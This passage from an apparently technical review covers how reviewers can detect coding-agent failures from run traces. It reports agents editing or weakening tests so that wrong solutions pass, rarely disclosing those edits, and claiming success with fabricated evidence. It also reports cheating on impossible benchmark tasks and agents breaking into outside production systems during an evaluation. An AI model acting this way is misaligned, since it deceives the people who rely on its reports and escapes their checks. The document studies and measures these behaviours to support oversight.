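| Total | 95 | 70 | 10 | 15 |

All 95 runs count as reward hacking if the definition is based on the act of editing. If it is based on the outcome, the 10 runs that hid a wrong answer count, and perhaps some of the 15 others in which the solution was wrong but didn't pass or nobody could settle the case. In the condition with neither policy nor tool, the overall rate of reward hacking is 23.6% if every edit counts and 15.3% if the 30 runs with correct solutions are excluded.

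Gomez gives three reasons for counting every edit. Researchers can set the rule in advance and apply it without deciding whether a solution is correct, a judgment that can depend on the validator. The rule matches the written policy, which bans the act whatever its result. It also follows the benchmark that supplied the problems, whose creators resolved a similar case the same way.

The first reason also applies to a review queue, because a program can detect a changed file but usually can't tell whether the solution is right. The act-based rule is therefore better for selecting runs, and the reviewer can consider the outcome after opening one. The rule does raise false alarms. For a reviewer looking only for hidden wrong answers, about one in ten of these 95 flags was correct.

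In this study, about 74% of runs with an edited test contained a correct solution, compared with roughly half of all runs. This is probably because faulty checkers rejected correct solutions and the agents then changed the tests. In the Qwen data, runs with an edited test were less likely than average to contain a correct solution, so test edits do not reliably predict failure.

Reading the submitted answer would have revealed very few of the edits. Agents disclosed the change in 3 of the 95 runs, and in none of the 10 that hid a wrong answer. Their reasoning was more informative. In a slightly larger set of runs with edited tests and correct solutions, 66% contained some concern about the tests in the reasoning or code comments. The messages just before the edit are thus a good place to look for an explanation. (The earlier signal for agents that name a conflict and then proceed could find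 some of these runs too.)

These numbers may not apply as well to other mixes of models, because two Gemini models made 85 of the 95 edits, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave all 10 hidden wrong answers. The three OpenAI models made only one edit, but they lacked the text-editing tool that other models had.

### When a test edit is legitimate

Some tasks require changing a test. If the task is to change what a function returns, a test that expects the old result has to change too. Kim and colleagues therefore check whether the new assertion is true under the correct fix. In one task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the reference fix stops `Min()` from raising an error when called without arguments. An agent that replaces the test for that error with a test of the new return value is doing what the task requires.

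The rule is harder to apply when the agent has misunderstood the task. It may write a wrong fix in good faith and then set the test's expected value to match. The new test is as strict as the old one, but it now expects the wrong result. About five of the confirmed cases of weakened tests were borderline in this way and might be mistakes rather than manipulation, although the reviewer has to reject the change either way.

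A reviewer usually has no reference fix, so they have to judge a test edit against the task's instructions instead. The task in the date parser run was to accept 29 February. Suppose the old test expected the parser to reject 29 February 2024. That date exists, so the agent was right to change the expected value. If the agent instead changed a test to expect the parser to accept 29 February 2023, the edit is wrong because that date doesn't exist, and nothing in the task supports it.

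The instructions also determine whether the agent may edit the tests. In Gomez's study, the prompt without the written policy told agents to write their solution in one file and keep going until it passed all the tests, but didn't forbid them to edit the test files. The policy banned "modifying, deleting, or narrowing test assertions, expected values, or test scope". Under that policy, even an agent that correctly repairs a faulty test breaks a rule, so it should report the fault instead.

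A vaguer instruction didn't have the same effect. In a fifth condition, the prompt only told agents to avoid reward hacking, which it defined as passing without a correct and general solution. Agents edited test files in 44 of 360 runs, compared with 35 runs when they had no instruction. The solution was correct in 33 of the 44, so many of these runs arguably didn't violate the prompt. A team can get a clear signal by stating which files the agent may change, because a program can check that rule without interpreting intentions.

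Some agents still take shortcuts when a policy explicitly bans them. The policy alone cut hard-coded answers from 50 to 12, but test edits only from 35 to 23. With both the policy and the reporting tool, 15 runs still had edited tests. Reports sent through the tool are also worth showing to a reviewer, since 153 of the 154 identified the actual fault in the checker.

### How often agents take shortcuts

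The published rates range from around 1% to 76%, mostly because the studies put agents in very different situations. Kim and colleagues found a rate of 1% to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, without inviting the agents to cheat. Gomez found 23.6% on problems chosen for their faulty checkers, which may reject an honest solution. On nine other problems with sound checkers, the rate was close to zero.

Gomez's average is also high because the full experiment included only models that took shortcuts in at least 8% of their screening runs. Across all fourteen models screened, the rate was 15.1%. Individual models ranged from 0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus to 55.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Fable 5 at 11.1% and Grok 4.5 at 37.8%. Each model's figure is based on 45 runs, so small differences between models mean little. Rates varied even more between problems than between models, from 2.5%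 to 77.5%.

The 76% figure comes from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, which Gomez cites. Its tests deliberately conflict with the task description, so an agent can pass only by ignoring what the task asked for. The figure is the highest cheating rate the study found, and stronger models generally cheated more. Because it measures what agents do when they cannot pass honestly, it provides little evidence of how often they cheat in practice.

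Instructions can affect how often a model takes shortcuts as much as the tests do. Jiang and colleagues' version with read-only tests used a prompt that counted recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs as success. The model took shortcuts in 21.6% of the test runs, compared with about 1% under a prompt that didn't permit this.

*The Verification Horizon* reports that "hacked" solutions across three variants of SWE-bench fell from 28.57% to 0.56% after the Qwen Team filtered out unreliable tasks and monitored the agent's behaviour during training. Clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

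A team with sound tests and ordinary instructions will therefore probably see a base rate of a few percent. Faulty tests would raise it, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests they aren't rare.

Cheating also occurs outside programming tests. Gomez cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that every model it tested in its cybersecurity evaluations cheated at least sometimes. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation encountered tasks that were impossible as configured, then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A check for test edits would not cover such behaviour, which involves network access and other systems.

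How evaluators score runs with shortcuts can greatly change a model's measured ability. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR reported a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Counting a cheating run as a success can only raise the estimate, so the larger figure partly reflects passes that the model didn't earn. In Gomez's screening, the same model took shortcuts in 6 of 45 runs.

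### How many flags are real

Even a good rule produces mostly false alarms when shortcuts are rare. Suppose agents tamper with tests in 2% of runs, and a rule flags 90% of those runs but also 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, the rule flags 18 of the 20 with tampering and 49 of the 980 without it. Only 18 of the 67 flagged runs involve tampering, a precision of about 27%.

In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ the share of tampering runs that the rule catches and $f$ the share of honest runs that it flags, then

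$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $r$ fixed at 90%, the precision changes as follows:

| Runs that tamper | Honest runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 82% |
| 2% | 5% | 27% |
| 2% | 1% | 65% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 3% |

A team designing a rule can't do much about the base rate, but it can reduce false alarms. Catching all 20 tampering runs instead of 18 would raise the precision only from 27% to 29%, whereas flagging 1% of honest runs instead of 5% would raise it to 65%. Kim and colleagues' rules, made without an effort to reduce false alarms, flagged about 21% of the runs in which the judges confirmed no shortcut, which is why so few of the flags were correct.

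The easiest improvement is to stop flagging every run that touches a test file. New tests are usually a good sign, and a program can separate them from deleted assertions, changed expected values and skip markers in existing tests. If the task explicitly asks for a behaviour change, edits to the tests of that behaviour can go in a separate column.

A precision of 27% is also more tolerable for test edits than it would be for a signal such as run length, because the flag points to one change in one file and the reviewer doesn't have to search the whole trace. The reviewer can compare the old and new assertions with the task description, and in many cases that will be enough to dismiss the flag or reject the run.

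## Wrong results with clean traces, and passing results with poor ones

All the signals so far depend on something that stands out in the trace, such as a failed command, a repeated search or an edited test. An agent that misunderstands the task can submit a wrong result without producing any of these.

Suppose a shop wants a list of orders placed in the last 30 days. The agent reads the code, writes a function that filters orders by shipping date instead of purchase date, adds a test with three shipping dates, runs it and submits. The trace has five steps and no tool errors, retries, loops or changes to existing tests. A correct run would have the same five steps and the same counts, so no score based on those counts could rank the wrong run above the right one for review.

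The misreading causes no error because the code does exactly what the agent intended, and a shell or interpreter only rejects commands and code that it can't run. A test could catch the mistake, but the agent wrote this one using the same wrong date. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents relied on wrong assumptions in several industrial projects, and warns that tests may miss such problems when they share the code's assumptions. It is a position paper without measurements. In one of the projects, which moved more than a million lines of COBOL to Java, the team could compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's, but most tasks have no such independent check.

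### How long an error stays hidden

Zhao and colleagues measured how long errors stay hidden in the 1,184 failed runs of their terminal-agent study. In each run, two annotators working from a language model's draft marked the step where the agent made the decisive error, the step after which it never recovered, and the step where trouble first became visible. The median was step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for the point after which the agent never recovered, and about step 16 for the first visible sign. The median run length was 27 steps.

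The first two medians are five steps apart, but the median gap within a run was one step, so agents usually had fewer than five steps to correct a decisive error. In 39% of the failed runs there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. "Beyond recovery" here means only that the agent didn't recover, since nobody tested whether it still could have.

Some failed runs never showed any evidence. The study doesn't report their share directly, but 28% of failed runs contained no visible error signal. If the step-16 median covers only runs that eventually showed a sign, as the paper's main text says, then only about 36% of all failed runs had shown one by that step. (The paper's description of its chart instead applies the figure to half of all failed runs.)

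As noted earlier, the share was almost the same for successful runs (26%). About two thirds of the runs without a visible error signal therefore failed, the same share as in the whole dataset. This also limits how well an error count can rank runs. A failed run with no errors ties with the 26% of successful runs that have none and ranks below all the others. Even if every other failed run had more errors than every successful run, the AUROC would be only

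$$0.72 \times 1 + 0.28 \times (0.26 \times 0.5) \approx 0.76$$

Errors can also disappear because the agent has given up part of the task. In one run, the agent had to create a directory at `/srv/shared` with certain access rules. It first tried `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, but this failed because `sudo` wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually built the directory in its own home folder. Its final check showed the access rules in place, but on the wrong directory. The visible errors came early and then stopped, the trend that Thakur's blog post associated with success.

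Zhao and colleagues also recorded what agents mainly did once a run was beyond recovery:

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Median remaining steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could no longer change the outcome | 28% | 9 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Stopped soon afterwards | 18% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 |

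Length and loop signals can flag runs with long repairs or repetition. The other three behaviours, which cover 61% of the failures, leave fewer extra steps. Late checks can make a run look careful because they raise the share of steps spent on validation. Fabricated success appeared at some point in 26% of failed runs, usually once they were beyond recovery. A check for unsupported success claims may catch some of it.

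### Reading a trace without the requirements

A reader who knows what the task required can recognise failures that the trace alone doesn't reveal. Zhao and colleagues tested this by showing Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 runs, half of them failed, and asking whether each run was already beyond recovery. Given only the task's name, the model caught 18.2% of the cases. When it also had the core requirements, it caught 28.8%. The improvement depended on what had gone wrong:

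| Cause of the failure | Caught with task name only | Caught with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Capability gap | 12% | 30% |

Ignored requirements were almost impossible to detect without the task's requirements, as the example of the shop's orders would suggest. They caused 14.9% of the failures, and false assumptions caused another 30.7%.

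The model raised few false alarms. It was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, in a sample where half of the runs had failed, and it flagged only 2% to 3% of the early excerpts from successful runs. But it rarely gave advance warning, flagging at most 8.7% of failures before they were beyond recovery. A reviewer with a finished run can see everything the agent did and may catch more. Even with the requirements, though, the model missed about seven in ten cases, so a reviewer shouldn't treat the lack of a flag as evidence that a run is sound.

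These results suggest that showing the task's requirements beside the signals would help, and doing so takes little effort. But it can't help with a run that nobody opens, so a team also needs to review some unflagged runs at random.

### The right file and the wrong fix

An agent can find and edit the right file and still fail. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 small-fix tasks that none of their 19 agents solved, comparing patches from the best-performing agents with the reference fix for each task. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute 10 of the 12 failures to a misjudgement about where or how broadly to change the code. In one of the other two, the agent abandoned a correct fix (django-15098), and in the other it used the wrong commands for formatting mathematical text.

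In one of the ten, the agent had to fix a bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution setting and keeps the original value separately. Matplotlib saved the doubled value with the figure, so the setting doubled again each time a user saved and reopened it, from 200 to 400 to 800. The reference fix adds three lines that restore the original value before saving. The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but it edited four other files, trying to stop the doubling on screen. Its run took 61 steps, about the median for OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, so its length would not have stood out in that agent's queue.

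According to Mehtiyev and Assunção, the agents' fixes compiled and passed the agents' own tests. The trace of such a fix can meet every condition in the earlier sections: the agent reads before editing, finds the relevant file and tests its last change. A reviewer can tell whether the change belongs in that part of the program only by knowing how the program's parts work together.

Little about the tasks themselves predicted that agents would fail them. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 90 features of the issue, the fix and the tests between these tasks and 25 equally small ones that every agent solved. Five features differed at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce among 90. The strongest difference, in the number of tests that had to go from failing to passing, is less likely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The unsolved tasks averaged 2.42 such tests and the solved ones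 1.24.

Flawed tests may have rejected correct work on some of the 12 tasks, since these are the kind of task that OpenAI audited. Comparing a patch with the reference fix isn't enough to tell, because a different design can also be acceptable.

### Passing runs with a poor process

A chaotic trace can also mislead, because the result may still pass its tests. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls such a run a "Lucky Pass". The study collected OpenHands runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and kept the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs. Of the 1,136 passing runs on those tasks, it classed 122 (10.7%) as Lucky, 785 as Solid and 229 as Ideal.

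Their program first labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping, taking earlier steps into account. It then merges other passing runs of the same task into a graph, in which runs share a path for as long as they take equivalent steps and branch where they differ. The score for a new run is

$$q = 0.25C + 0.25H + 0.18S + 0.12W + 0.10A + 0.10O$$

Each term ranges from 0 to 100:

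- $C$ is the share of the closest path in the graph that the run covers.
- $H$ is coherence, explained below.
- $S$ is the share of the reference's types of activity that the run includes.
- $W$ measures how similar the order of those activities is.
- $A$ measures how well the individual steps match, including their order.
- $O$ is 100 if the run passed and 0 if it failed.

Coherence depends on how the agent moves between activities. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

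$$H = 100 \times \frac{F}{F+B} \times \left(1-\frac{r}{T}\right)$$

where $F$ is the number of forward moves, such as from reading to editing, $B$ the number of backward moves, such as from testing to reading, $r$ the number of blind retries and $T$ the total number of moves. Suppose an agent reads, edits, tests, repeats the test without changing anything, then reads, edits and tests again. It makes six moves, of which four are forward, one is backward and one is a blind retry. Its coherence is 100 × 4/5 × 5/6, or about 67. An agent that reads, edits and tests once scores 100.

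Resemblance to other passing runs makes up 65% of the total score, so an agent can lose points for a sound but unusual approach. A passing run is Lucky if it scores below 47. That cutoff comes from a pilot in which 46.4 best separated passing from failing runs, but the pilot used different score weights. The 10.7% therefore depends on a fairly arbitrary threshold.

The program sorted the 122 Lucky Passes into five groups:

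| Group | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests accepted | 41 |
| Short run with no verification | 19 |
| Valid but different approach | 15 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

The paper describes the approach in 15 of the runs as a valid alternative, so those runs don't belong in a list of poor processes. Without them, the share falls to 9.4%.

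It is unclear whether the other patches are worse than those from Ideal runs. The program grouped runs using measurements of their traces, so "partial fix" means that the run covered little of what other passing runs did. The main results include no stricter tests of these patches, and the paper describes all 122 as correct even though it calls 41 of them partial. The differently weighted score separated passing from failing runs with an AUROC of 0.766, so process and outcome are related, but this doesn't show that patches from low-scoring passing runs have undetected defects.

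The 41 apparent partial fixes and the 19 unverified runs are the most worth checking, because part of the required behaviour may be missing or untested. The 42 runs with repeated attempts wasted time and tokens, but the patch that finally worked may be as good as any other.

The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Some of that difference may reflect working style, since a model that works differently from the others will match the graph less well. The task matters too, because ten tasks account for 63% of the Lucky Passes.

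Few teams could use this score on everyday work, where an agent rarely solves the same task five times. They would also miss many wrong results if they checked only passing runs with a poor process. Yao and colleagues found that about a third of passing runs in their data broke some requirement. If the same share did so here, Lucky Passes would make up less than a third of the wrong results, even if every Lucky Pass was wrong.

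### Finding defects with the trace

Luo and colleagues tested whether a trace helps a reviewer find defects in the code. Three coding agents attempted the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and produced 339 code changes. A model then compared each change with a reference solution and listed 882 problems in total. In an earlier trial on 100 pull requests, this method recovered an average of 81% of the human reviewers' comments.

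GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the changes through two review tools, without seeing the reference solutions. Access to the full trace improved results for code written by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but made them slightly worse for code written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The average gain, reported earlier, may be small partly because the reviewers opened only about 10% of the trace's text.

The four other arrangements did better. In the first, the reviewer saw the task request and the agent's messages, but no tool calls or results. In the second, the reviewer chose its own evidence from the trace before reading the code. In the third, it turned the trace into questions linked to specific events and then checked them against the code. In the fourth, it read the code first and then used the trace to challenge its own conclusions.

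| What the reviewer used besides the code change | All problems found | Problems behind a task failure found | Comments written | Median cost per review (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.03% | 22.90% | 1,945 | 0.36–0.56 |
| Request and agent's messages | 29.03% | 30.81% | 1,890 | 0.45–0.60 |
| Its own selection from the trace | 27.83% | 31.65% | 1,807 | 0.60–0.91 |
| Questions linked to the trace | 30.35% | 40.40% | 1,994 | 1.13–2.06 |
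| Trace after reading the code | 27.08% | 32.49% | 2,145 | 0.71–1.06 |

The comment counts are totals over the six combinations of coding agent and review tool, and the costs are ranges across them. The largest gain, from 22.90% to 40.40%, is uncertain because only 51 of the listed problems explained a task failure.

Luo and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, since a comment that matches nothing on the list may still be correct. The comment counts suggest that any increase in false alarms was modest. With the linked questions, the reviewer wrote 2.5% more comments than with the code change alone but found about a third more of the listed problems. With the agent's messages, it wrote slightly fewer comments and still found more problems. The reviewer therefore didn't find more problems simply by commenting more, though its comments could have contained more errors.

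A larger problem is that reviewers who saw only the code change had no separate description of the task, while every other arrangement included the request. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing what the code was supposed to do, as it did for the model in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. A comparison with reviewers who had the code change and the request, but no trace, would separate the effect of the request from that of the trace.

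The agent's messages worked almost as well as the most expensive arrangement, even though they omit the tool calls and results that a program uses to compute most signals. They can help partly because they sometimes contain an assumption that a reviewer can test. In one task, an agent had to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects and lets developers replace the standard conversion with their own. The agent wrote that its new code would still use those custom conversions. The reviewer tested this by registering a custom conversion that always returned 999. The new code ignored it and returned 1, a plausible value that caused no error.

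An error that the agent fixed can also point to a remaining defect. In a task on FastAPI, a framework for building web services, a test failed because the code applied settings in the wrong order of priority. The agent fixed the code and 11 tests passed, which would count as a successful recovery in the error signals. The reviewer then tested the same priority rule with one group of web addresses nested inside another and found that the code had turned an unset option into "off", so the outer setting could no longer turn it on.

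Reading the code change without the trace still found some problems that the linked questions missed. For code written by GPT-5.5 and reviewed in one of the tools, both methods found 71 problems, the linked questions found another 58, and reading the code change alone found another 28.

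## How well the signals together predict failure

Most of the signals described so far separate failed runs from successful ones only weakly, but a program can combine them into one score. A run that ends with both an unresolved error and an untested edit would then rank above a run with only one of these. The combined score helps less when the reviewer already knows how hard the task was, because much of what such scores detect is task difficulty.

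### From several signals to one score

The simplest score is a weighted sum of the signals. A team might give a run two points if an error is unresolved at the end, one if the agent didn't test its last edit, and one if the run is unusually long. This requires no past data, but the team has to guess the points, and the score counts the same problem twice when signals overlap.

Logistic regression replaces the guesses with weights fitted to past runs whose outcomes the team knows. If $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the signals, the estimated probability of failure is

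$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_mx_m$$

Suppose the fit gives $b = -3$ and weights of 1.2 for the unresolved error, 0.8 for the untested edit and 0.5 for the unusual length. A run with none of these signals has an estimated risk of 5%. A run with the error and the untested edit has $z = -1$ and a risk of 27%, and adding the unusual length raises it to 38%. When two signals overlap, the fit reduces their weights to avoid counting the same problem twice. Weights can also be negative. Loops should probably have a negative weight on website tasks, where Cho and colleagues found more of them in successful runs.

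In this model, each signal shifts $z$ by a fixed amount per unit, regardless of the other signals. Unusually short and unusually long runs can both be suspect, which boosted trees can represent but a single weight on length can't. A decision tree sorts runs by a few conditions, such as "more than 60 steps" and then "no test after the last edit", and assigns a value to each resulting group. Boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones.

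*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses boosted trees to stop a benchmark run once its outcome seems clear, which makes benchmarks cheaper. After every step, the program computes 115 features of the agent's behaviour, including counts of each type of action, the time since the last edit or test, repeated searches and the errors seen so far. It adds 320 features of the text and, where a benchmark publishes reference solutions, 82 features related to those solutions. One model estimates the chance of success and another the chance of failure, and the program stops the run when either estimate passes a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, the program stopped 34.8% of the runs on SWE-bench Verified and predicted the outcome correctly for 95.0% of them.

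Logistic regression on the same features stopped only 9.7% of the runs, and 43.8% of those stops were correct. That is worse than a coin toss, so the lack of interactions between signals probably isn't the whole explanation.

With less data, logistic regression can instead do better than more complex models. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained several kinds of model on features of the agent's token probabilities. They used 100 to 400 question-answering runs, far fewer than the 7,805 SWE-bench Verified runs that Shi and colleagues had. Logistic regression had lower and steadier errors than boosted trees or neural networks. It is therefore probably the better starting point for a team with a few hundred labelled runs, and it also lets a reviewer see how much each signal contributed.

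The choice of signals seems to matter less than having a variety. When Shi and colleagues removed any one of their five groups of behavioural features, such as the counts or the error indicators, the share of runs stopped changed by at most half a percentage point. Removing all five cut that share from 34.8% to 23.4%. The groups carry overlapping information, so a team whose traces lack one kind of data may lose little.

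### Keeping runs of one task together

A team has to test a score on runs that it didn't use for training. If it splits the runs at random, however, runs of the same task will often end up in both the training set and the test set. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks ten times each, always failing half of the tasks and always solving the others. The only feature is the length of the task description, which is different for every task and unrelated to difficulty. A boosted model can learn that descriptions of 412 words go with failure, because other runs of that task failed in the training set. Its AUROC will be close to 1 on the test runs but about 0.5 on new tasks.

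The remedy is to put all runs of a task in the same set. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this for their trace-based predictors. They divided the tasks into groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the others.

Shi and colleagues instead trained on the runs of all agents but one and tested on the runs of the remaining agent. The training runs apparently covered the same tasks as the test runs. Since the features included the text of the task and, on SWE-bench Verified, the name of the repository, the trees could learn which tasks agents tend to fail. This test suits a benchmark, where new agents repeatedly attempt the same tasks. A reviewer whose agents mostly get new tasks should expect lower accuracy.

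The split between training and test runs should match how the team will use the score. A team about to switch models should test the score on runs from a model that was left out of training. If the team keeps receiving work from new codebases, it should leave out whole codebases.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

Splitting by task stops a predictor from memorising individual tasks, but it can still learn what hard tasks have in common. To measure how much of a score's success comes from this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used runs in which the same model attempted the same task several times. They call each model-task pair a unit.

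An AUROC over all runs, or pooled AUROC, compares every failed run with every successful one. Some of these pairs come from the same unit and the rest from different units, so the pooled figure is a weighted average of the two:

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

The weight $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same unit. If $f_u$ attempts failed and $s_u$ succeeded in unit $u$, it equals

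$$\frac{\sum_u f_u s_u}{\left(\sum_u f_u\right)\left(\sum_u s_u\right)}$$

The paper calls $A_{\text{within}}$ the within-task AUROC, though it holds both the task and the model fixed.

The earlier example of two Django tasks shows how this works. The agent solved one task nine times in ten and the other once in ten, and each run's score was its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs. Each task contributes 1 × 9 pairs of its own, so $w = 0.18$, and since both runs in such a pair have the same score, $A_{\text{within}} = 0.500$. Of the other 82 pairs, 81 match a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy one, and the score ranks them correctly. It gets the remaining pair wrong. So $A_{\text{cross}} = 81/82$, or about 0.988, and

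$$A_{\text{pool}} = 0.18 \times 0.500 + 0.82 \times 0.988 = 0.900$$

With more tasks, $w$ shrinks quickly. For a hundred tasks, half like the easy one and half like the hard one, $w$ would be 0.0036. In the coding and assistant datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, it was at most 0.00068. At that weight, improving a score from useless to perfect at telling apart runs of the same unit would raise the pooled AUROC by only 0.0003, so the pooled AUROC barely reflects that ability.

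### What the trace adds to difficulty

The most direct test used 6,727 runs from LiveClawBench, the benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, in which 17 models attempted most tasks about three times each. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared what different kinds of information could predict:

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did the task | 0.568 | 0.500 |
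| Features of the complete trace | 0.726 | 0.587 |
| Difficulty level and subject area of the task | 0.826 | 0.500 |
| Outcomes of the same model's other attempts at the task | 0.894 | 0.500 |
| Other attempts and the trace | 0.923 | Not defined |

The trace is informative, but adding it to the outcomes of other attempts raised the pooled AUROC by only 0.029. As described earlier, Shi and Assunção found a similar result for coding, where a measure of issue difficulty predicted failure much better than traces of runs in progress.

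The last row has no within-task figure because the researchers had to leave each run's own outcome out of its history score. If one of three attempts at a task failed, the failed attempt has a history of two successes, while each successful attempt has a history of one success and one failure. Ranking the attempts by history would therefore make the failed one look least likely to fail.

The within-task figure of 0.587 is also uncertain because it is based on only 1,000 pairs of a successful and a failed attempt. These pairs come from the 500 units that had both outcomes, each of which had three attempts and so supplied two pairs.

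#### Two sets of coding runs

On coding tasks, how well the signals predict failure depends on the dataset. In 80,036 SWE-agent runs by three Llama-3 models, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.543 after five, 0.599 after ten and 0.653 after twenty. In 67,074 OpenHands runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 over the same range, although the pooled AUROC was about 0.67.

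Part of the rise in the first dataset could have come from runs dropping out, since fewer than half lasted twenty turns. But when the researchers followed only the runs that lasted at least ten turns, the figure still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. They also reran the first dataset with the eight features available for the second. This changed the results by at most 0.035, so the choice of features doesn't explain the difference.

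A better explanation may be that weaker agents fail more visibly. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC was lower for more capable models (a correlation of −0.66). It was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These values are rough because each is based on about 59 pairs on average. The Llama models showed the same pattern, with an AUROC after ten turns of 0.636 for the smallest and 0.569 for the largest. If the pattern continues, a score that works for today's agent may work less well for a more capable successor.

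#### Complete traces

The turn-by-turn figures use partial traces because the study mainly asked whether a program should stop a run early. A reviewer has the complete trace, which contains more information:

| Runs | Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveClawBench, 17 models | Trace features | 0.726 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands | EarlyEval's features | up to 0.77 | below 0.58 |
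| Two smaller open models on SWE-bench | Behavioural features | Not reported | 0.656 |

The complete trace may therefore carry a little information about the individual run, even for the Qwen3-Coder runs. But most of the pooled AUROC could be achieved before the run began. EarlyEval's model, retrained for this test with separate tasks for training and evaluation, reached an AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything.

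A complete trace also includes the run's final length. Some earlier studies tested predictors after the first quarter of each run, but the number of turns in that quarter reveals the final length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the method of Cho and colleagues and found an AUROC of 0.63 at the first quarter, compared with 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that provided about the same amount of input. Final length alone reached 0.61. Revealing the length is a flaw in a test of early prediction, but reviewers of finished runs can use it.

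In the study's simulations on one dataset, stopping runs early saved enough to be worthwhile only if the within-task AUROC was about 0.84 to 0.93, far above what any early predictor achieved. A much weaker score can be useful for review, because a reviewer who opens a good run loses only some reading time, while stopping a good run wastes the run.

### A queue of tasks or several attempts at one

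When a queue contains different tasks, difficulty is useful information, as it was for run length. Pooled AUROC is the right measure for such a queue, and a good score should include whatever the team knows about each task.

Teams differ in how much they know about a task's difficulty. They have past attempts at the same task only when the work recurs, as with a weekly report or a routine update. Labels can partly replace past attempts. On LiveClawBench, a difficulty level and a subject area predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.826, but those difficulty levels were unusually informative, with failure rates of 31%, 71% and 96%. On the two large coding datasets, the issue text and repository name gave AUROCs of only 0.598 and 0.616. The trace probably adds more when a team knows this little about difficulty, because a long, troubled run is itself a sign of a hard task.

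Some teams have an agent attempt a task a few times and keep the best result. Task difficulty is then the same for every attempt, so only the within-task figures apply. If exactly one of two attempts failed, choosing by a score with a within-task AUROC between 0.587 and 0.656 would pick the successful one 59% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Comparing the submitted results or running more tests is probably a better use of the reviewer's time.

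In the coding and LiveClawBench data, only 22% to 41% of units had both successful and failed attempts. In the other units, every recorded attempt had the same outcome, so it wouldn't have mattered which one the team kept.

The difference between the two situations also exists outside coding. On customer-service tasks from tau2-bench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each run by the failure rate of the agent's other attempts at the same task. This score doesn't use the trace, yet its median AUROC across 18 combinations of domain, model and configuration was 0.855. The result shows how much task difficulty can raise a pooled AUROC. They didn't test trace features on these tasks, so the result doesn't show how well a customer-service trace reveals a bad run.

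### Calibration

Ranking runs only requires a score that puts them in the right order, but other decisions require a probability of failure. For example, a team may want to open every run with at least a 10% risk of failure, or estimate how many failures remain among the unopened runs by adding up their risks. For these uses, the score has to be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of runs with a score of 0.2 should fail, and likewise for other values.

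Expected calibration error (ECE) is a common measure of how closely scores match actual failure rates. It groups runs with similar scores, takes the gap between the average score and the actual failure rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 60 runs have a score of 0.2 and nine of them fail (15%), while 40 runs have a score of 0.7 and 20 of them fail (50%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

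A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. If one run in ten fails and every run gets a score of 0.1, the ECE is zero, but the AUROC is 0.5. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for failure and 0 for success), reflects both calibration and how well the score separates failures from successes. In the LiveClawBench test, adding the trace to the outcomes of other attempts improved the ranking, as measured by AUROC, but the Brier score stayed at 0.103, so the probabilities were about as accurate as before.

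Boosted trees often produce poorly calibrated scores. Shi and colleagues correct this with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on runs kept out of training:

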